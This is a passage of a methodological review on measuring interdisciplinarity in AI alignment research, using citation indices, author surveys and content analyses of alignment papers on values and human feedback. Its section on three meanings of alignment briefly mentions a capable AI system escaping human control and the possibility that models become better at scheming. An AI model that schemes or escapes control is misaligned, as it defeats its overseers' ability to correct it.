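Researchers can also measure a paper's interdisciplinarity by its authors' fields instead of its references. *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang, 2018) compares the two methods on 43,667 publications by Italian professors. Italy suits this comparison because its university system assigns every professor to exactly one of 370 fields. The study's index of reference diversity has a minimum of 1, which means that all of a paper's references fall within one subject category.

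| Authors | Publications | Average reference diversity | Share with the minimum score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author | 19,286 | 2.95 | 13.7% |
| Several authors, one field | 16,624 | 3.32 | 7.1% |
| Several authors, several fields | 7,757 | 3.86 | 4.9% |

On average, the two approaches agree. Diversity also rises with the number of fields, from 3.74 for two fields to 4.46 for three and 5.21 for four. But scores vary widely within each group. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations suggests that a random paper by authors from several fields would have more diverse references than a random paper by several authors from one field only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

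The three most diverse reference lists in the dataset all belong to single-author papers. The most diverse is in a physicist's paper on Voronoi tessellations, which divide space into cells around a set of points. Its references cover 31 subject categories, and the author's two papers on the subject cite journals in fields such as anatomy, forestry and water resources. Abramo and colleagues find such cases hard to explain. One possible reason is that tessellations are useful in many sciences, so a list of their applications includes references from all of them. If so, the highest diversity score in the dataset came from listing examples and involved little integration of disciplines.

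Asking the authors produces a third answer. Weston, Terkowitz and Ford (2018), in *2553 Authors’ perceptions of the interdisciplinarity of their research*, surveyed the corresponding authors of 100 papers with at least one author at Johns Hopkins University, and 76 replied. They also classified each paper by its authors' affiliations:

| Author's description | Affiliations in several disciplines | Affiliations in one discipline |
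|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary | 30 | 24 |
| Unidisciplinary | 6 | 16 |

Classifying papers by affiliation agrees with their authors' own judgments on 46 papers, or 61%. Chance would produce 49% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.23. Classifying by affiliation missed 24 of the 54 papers that their authors considered interdisciplinary. Authors' opinions aren't a reliable standard either. Of the 42 authors who said only one discipline had contributed to their paper, half still called it interdisciplinary.

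*Are bibliometric measures consistent with scientists' perceptions?* examines the same question for citation indicators, using papers from a Japanese institute that promotes interdisciplinary research. The heads of research groups rated their own papers on a four-level scale, and an internal panel reviewed the ratings. The indicators did not match the ratings, and the pattern varied between fields. The scientists had some reason to rate their papers generously, because the ratings were part of the institute's yearly evaluation. Observing research as it happens would be a more independent check. *Validating indicators of interdisciplinarity* (2013) does this by linking bibliometric measures to studies of engineering laboratories.

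### Integration that leaves no citation

All these indicators miss ideas that influence a paper but are not cited in it. Suppose a sociologist at a safety laboratory notices that the people who rate a model's answers interpret "harmful" differently depending on where they live, and she rewrites their instructions. The laboratory's next paper describes the new instructions but cites no sociology, because she drew on her training rather than on a particular article.

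A co-authorship network might record someone's contribution, but only if they were listed as an author and the analyst knew their background. *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Co-Authorship Networks at Multiple Scales* warns that a person's department is a poor guide to their experience in interdisciplinary research.

Advice is even harder to trace through citations. A philosopher may persuade a colleague that an experiment confuses two meanings of "honesty", and the colleague may redesign it, but at best the philosopher appears in the acknowledgements. Some ideas also become so familiar that people stop citing their source. For example, an engineer can compare two policies by expected utility without citing anyone in economics or decision theory.

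*Analysing Institutions Interdisciplinarity by Extensive Use of Rao-Stirling Diversity Index* acknowledges that references give no information about the process that led to interdisciplinary work. To study that process, researchers would need historical data and interviews. For a sample of safety papers, they could ask each paper's authors which people and ideas changed the project, then check how many of these appear in the references. They could also compare early drafts with the published version to see when a reference to another discipline was added. A reference added after peer review is unlikely to have shaped the experiment.

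### Why the counts are still useful

The opposite error, citation without integration, is probably much more common. An invented example of 1,000 safety papers shows how the two errors combine. Fifty papers integrate ideas from ethics, and 40 of these cite ethics research. Of the other 950, 285 (30%) cite it in passing.

| | Cite ethics research | Do not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate ideas from ethics | 40 | 10 |
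| Do not integrate them | 285 | 665 |
| Share that integrate them | 12% | 1.5% |

Simply counting citations would turn up 325 papers with a link to ethics, more than six times the number that integrate it. A paper with such a citation has only a 12% chance of being integrative, compared with 1.5% for a paper without one, so counting is a good way to identify papers that probably contain no integration.

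Missing citations are much stronger evidence for a whole field than for a single paper. Suppose again that an integrative paper has an 80% chance of citing the other discipline. If a field contained just five such papers, the chance that none of them cited it would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Finding no citations at all would be strong evidence of little or no integration. This assumes that the papers are independent and that the database records their references. The second assumption is doubtful for reports and law journals.

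The explainable AI collection contains more than 5,000 papers, most of them in computer science, but the computer science papers seem to cite law only 54 or 108 times. Even if every citation reflected careful reading, very few of these papers could have drawn on legal research through their references. The low total is more informative than the concentration of citations on "Accountable Algorithms", although it may be low partly because law articles are missing or mislabelled in the data.

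Counting references also takes less labor than interpreting them. Sudharsan and colleagues needed five people to label about 1,000 references by purpose, while software extracted all 50,050. Calatrava (2016), in *Quantifying Interdisciplinarity in the Face of Uncertainty*, names objectivity as another advantage of bibliometric methods, though "repeatability" would be more accurate. Two people who apply the same formula to the same data will get the same number, whereas two readers may interpret the same citation differently. But Wang and Schneider's results show that the number depends heavily on which formula is chosen.

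Citation counts are useful for following a field over time because they can be repeated under the same rules. If the share of safety papers that cite ethics rose from 10% to 30% under fixed rules, the increase would reflect a change in the papers, not in the counting method, even if most of the citations were shallow. Researchers could then read and label a sample of citations from each year to find out whether authors were building on more ethics research or only mentioning it more often.

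Abramo and colleagues recommend combining several indicators with expert review and a reading of the content. A citation count can make the reading manageable. In the invented example, someone who read only the 325 papers that cite ethics would find 40 of the 50 integrative ones with a third of the work. Reading a random 100 of the remaining 675 would turn up one or two more on average, enough for a rough estimate of how many integrative papers don't cite ethics.

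## What alignment papers say about values and society

In 2026, two teams studied the content of alignment papers, rather than the links, to see how the papers treat human values. What an AI system should be aligned with is partly a question for philosophy and the social sciences, so the teams' findings give some evidence of how far technical researchers draw on those disciplines.

### Sorting 497 papers

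*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews alignment research in language processing. It calls alignment sociotechnical when it concerns whether a system's behaviour is socially desirable, for example fair and respectful. A paper that only makes training more efficient would be technical.

The researchers began with 34,135 English abstracts in the ACL Anthology, published between 2022 and 5 August 2025. They kept the 1,089 papers with at least two matches to these words or word stems: "align", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforc", "prefer" and "sociotech". They used a topic model to divide these papers into clusters and removed the clusters on other subjects, such as medicine, translation and code generation. Three master's students in computational linguistics then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and judged 497 to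 be about alignment, 206 of them technical and 291 sociotechnical.

The sociotechnical share, 59%, depends on the search. The search terms included "moral" and "value", which tend to return papers on social questions, but not "oversight" or "interpretability". One of the clusters that Dönmez and Falenska removed was about agents, a central subject in safety research. The 59% therefore describes what this search found in one community's publications and can't be generalised to alignment research. The label "sociotechnical" is also the reviewers' own, since "sociotech" appears in only four abstracts in the period.

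The students practised on two batches of 50 papers and discussed their disagreements after each. From the first batch to the second, their average Cohen's kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.80 for whether a paper was about alignment, and from 0.57 to 0.73 for whether it had a social aspect. They labelled the other papers individually. With groups of this size, a kappa of 0.73 corresponds to about 87% agreement, so a second reader would probably have classified about 65 of the 497 papers differently. Many of those changes would cancel out, so the overall split is more reliable than the label on any one paper.

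### A quarter without a clear target

The students also noted each paper's alignment target, meaning the behaviour that its authors want from the system. Dönmez and Falenska dropped ten papers that went beyond text and merged similar labels for the other 281. A paper could have more than one label. These were the most common:

| Alignment target | Times used |
|---|---|
| Underspecified | 69 |
| Safety | 62 |
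| Culture | 33 |
| Social and demographic groups | 32 |
| Personalisation | 31 |
| Morals and ethics | 26 |
| Factual accuracy | 22 |
| Bias and fairness | 19 |
| Values | 15 |

The students labelled 69 papers, a quarter of the total, "underspecified" because their abstracts did not clearly state a target. Some of these papers may well state one in the main text. Dönmez and Falenska did not report agreement on the target labels, and the students noticed that authors used "safety", "fairness" and "values" in very different senses. The quarter is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how often abstracts leave the target unclear.

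As a complement to the labels, Dönmez and Falenska grouped the abstracts by their words. They gave each word or two-word phrase a score that was high if it was frequent in one abstract but rare in the others. The scores form a table X, with a row for each abstract and a column for each term. An algorithm then looked for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product comes close to X:

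$$X \approx WH$$

W contains the weight of each of ten topics in each abstract, and H contains the weight of each term in each topic. Each paper counts only under the topic with the largest weight, so an abstract with weights of 0.5 on morality and 0.4 on culture counts under morality.

Two topics about learning from human preferences contain 75 papers, and three topics about values, morals and culture contain 66. The safety topic has only 32 papers, although the students used the safety label 62 times. Papers on training models with preference data to make them less harmful could explain part of the gap, since their aim is safety but most of their vocabulary is about preferences.

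### Whether a theory does any work

Dönmez and Falenska closely read all the papers on values, morals and culture to see whether each one based these concepts on an established theory. They list examples of each approach but don't give totals. Counting the examples gives 24 papers that use a recognised theory, 8 that define the concept in their own way and 34 that define it loosely.

| Concept | Uses a recognised theory | Defines the concept loosely |
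|---|---|---|
| Values | 7 | 14 |
| Morals | 11 | 10 |
| Culture | 6 | 10 |

A paper in the middle column might give a language model a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a standard theory in social psychology, and compare its answers with those of people. The theory determines what the researchers measure. In the last column, "values" can mean whatever raters happened to prefer, or a pattern of activity inside the model. Both kinds of paper could cite Schwartz in their introductions, and both would have "human values" in their abstracts, so neither a citation count nor a topic map would distinguish them.

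By this count, a little over a third of the papers that deal most directly with values use social science in a way that shapes the research. Deep citations were rare in the study of citation purposes, which would suggest a much smaller share, but these papers are the most likely to need social science theories.

### Ninety-four influential papers

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) selected papers by influence for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each, including the one that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. All four are about training AI systems with human feedback or about assistants trained to be helpful and harmless. The researchers then searched for papers on value alignment that cited this work between 2016 and 2024, and found 576. They ranked these by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only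 in passing, and kept 94.

They scored each paper on thirteen questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology. The questions included whether the paper defines value, whether it assumes one basic kind of value (monism) or several (pluralism), and whether it finds values in people's choices or in principles. Another was whether its account of values is "thick", meaning rooted in the life of a particular society, or "thin". Each question had two possible answers, plus "not applicable". Two of them read each paper.

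| Finding | Share | Readers' agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not say whose values to follow | 91% | 80% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.27 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.43 |
| Uses preferences to stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.37 |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Gives a thin account of values | 66% | 53% | 0.07 |
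| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.20 |

Smart and colleagues describe agreement as high, averaging around 85%, but the fifteen figures they publish average 70%. Alpha is low partly because the answers are so lopsided that two readers would often agree by chance. But lopsided answers do not explain the 53% agreement on thin and thick accounts, and the 66% in that row is weak evidence.

The percentages also seem to count readers' answers rather than papers. Smart and colleagues report that 29 papers stated how many people had rated a model's responses, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not state the number. If both figures counted papers, 126 papers would have had human raters, but the sample had only 94. Two readers per paper would give about 188 answers, enough to include those 126.

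On that reading, the two readers answered that a paper defined or described values 21% of the time, and they disagreed about 25% of the papers. Both therefore found a definition or description in about 9% of papers (21 minus half of 25), only one did in 25%, and neither did in about two thirds. Even by the more generous reader's standard, most of these papers don't explain what they mean by values.

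### Economics inside the method

Smart and colleagues argue that alignment research takes its theory of value from economics, mostly without acknowledging it. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. A common way to train language models does something similar by showing a person two responses, A and B, and recording which one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores:

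$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, a rater should choose A about 73% of the time. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, much as a consumer in an economics textbook maximises utility.

This process can erase disagreement. If half the raters always choose a blunt answer and the other half always choose a tactful one, both answers get the same score, as they would if nobody cared about the difference. Smart and colleagues conclude that researchers who use such methods are committed to treating values as individual, static and reducible to one scale.

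The conclusion goes too far. An engineer can maximise a score because the mathematics is convenient, without believing that values work this way. The InstructGPT paper itself says that the model was trained to follow the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and researchers, and not human values more broadly. Using a formula that economists also use is not the same as drawing on economic research. Still, a citation count would miss this kind of influence.

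The choice of starting papers explains much of the result. Papers that cite the main work on learning from preferences will usually take the same approach, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not surprising" to find utility maximisation in most of them. A philosopher's article on value alignment could enter the sample only if it cited one of the four starting papers.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, selected papers almost the opposite way. They searched Scopus and generally included papers only if they tried to define value alignment, which gave 172 papers. After a second round of screening removed work focused on governance, a single reader coded 85 of them in full. Because the selection favours papers with a definition, this sample can't show how many papers lack one. McKinlay and colleagues still found the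 definitions "diverse and often shallow". The two samples therefore support the same conclusion about definitions despite their opposite biases, though neither supports a precise percentage for the field.

### Three meanings of alignment

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that "AI alignment" covers aims that can conflict. They distinguish three:

- Task reliability: the system does what its developers want.
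- Social judiciousness: the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful trends in society.
- Takeover avoidance: a highly capable future system does not pursue goals that lead it to escape human control.

A recommendation system that maximises clicks but makes its users addicted achieves the first aim but not the second. Other conflicts are less obvious. If a language model made fewer false statements, it would reduce misinformation, which serves social judiciousness. But the same improvement may make the model more competent, and researchers who worry about takeover fear competence in a system with the wrong goals.

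Jha and colleagues accept that some work can serve more than one aim. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, with little loss of the capabilities that matter for task reliability. They describe possible conflicts but don't measure how often they occur, and they leave future experiments to test whether reducing false statements also makes models better at scheming. Their argument still shows a weakness of topic maps, which can place two papers on "alignment" close together even if success in one would count as a setback in the other.

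### Co-authorship mistaken for citation

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, so their 83.1% figure doesn't directly measure who cites whom. Jha and colleagues, however, support their argument by writing that Roytburg and Miller investigated citation patterns and found high "citation homophily" in AI safety and AI ethics.

Suppose 100 safety papers and 100 ethics papers have no authors in common, but 40% of each group's references are to the other group's papers. Co-authorship homophily is then 100%, while citation homophily is 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

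Evidence from other fields is mixed on how closely citation patterns follow co-authorship patterns. *A small world of citations?* (2011) reports that, apart from direct self-citations, authors show little tendency to cite people near them in the co-authorship network. *A network-based citation indicator of scientific performance* (2018) reports that citations are more likely to come from nearby authors. Self-citations could account for part of the difference if the later study included them. *Intellectual and social similarity among scholarly journals* (2019) found in three fields that journals with authors in common also tend to appear together in reference lists. Separation in co-authorship therefore makes separation in citation more likely, but the degree of one can't be inferred from the degree of the other.

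The mistake affects Jha and colleagues' recommendation that major conferences have separate submission tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment. They say the supposed citation pattern supports this. If safety researchers rarely cited ethics papers, one could reasonably doubt that they knew the ethics literature well enough to review it. Rarely writing papers with ethicists is a much weaker reason for doubt. Roytburg and Miller drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same data and proposed joint tracks with mixed review panels.

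Jha and colleagues are also right that no count of links, of any type, can show whether two communities' aims conflict. People with incompatible aims may cite each other often in order to disagree, and a lack of links may only mean that people with compatible aims have never met.

### The reader's own discipline

Reviewers bring their own biases to the papers they read, as two reviews' treatment of Schwartz's theory of values shows. Dönmez and Falenska, who work in language processing, count studies that use psychological questionnaires as well grounded, and they recommend Schwartz's theory for describing tensions between values. Smart and colleagues, who draw heavily on anthropology, consider the theory "ultimately monistic" because it settles conflicts by ranking values. A paper that tests a language model with Schwartz's questionnaire could therefore count as good use of social science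 in one review and as part of the problem in the other. The difference would come from the teams' disagreement about which social science better explains values, not from a misreading of the paper.

Smart and colleagues say that their readers are not interchangeable and do not claim that their survey is objective. This is a fair description of interpretive work, but another team could get different percentages from the same 94 papers. The sample is also small. Even if it had been random, the 79% without a definition would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A larger sample would reduce that margin but not the effect of the starting papers or the readers' training.

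Two anthropologists, two economists and two machine-learning researchers could score the same 50 papers to test whether disciplinary training affects the scores. If readers agreed much more within disciplines than across them, the scores would depend partly on the reader's discipline. Questions on which all six agreed, perhaps including whether a paper defines values, would be the safest for comparing fields.
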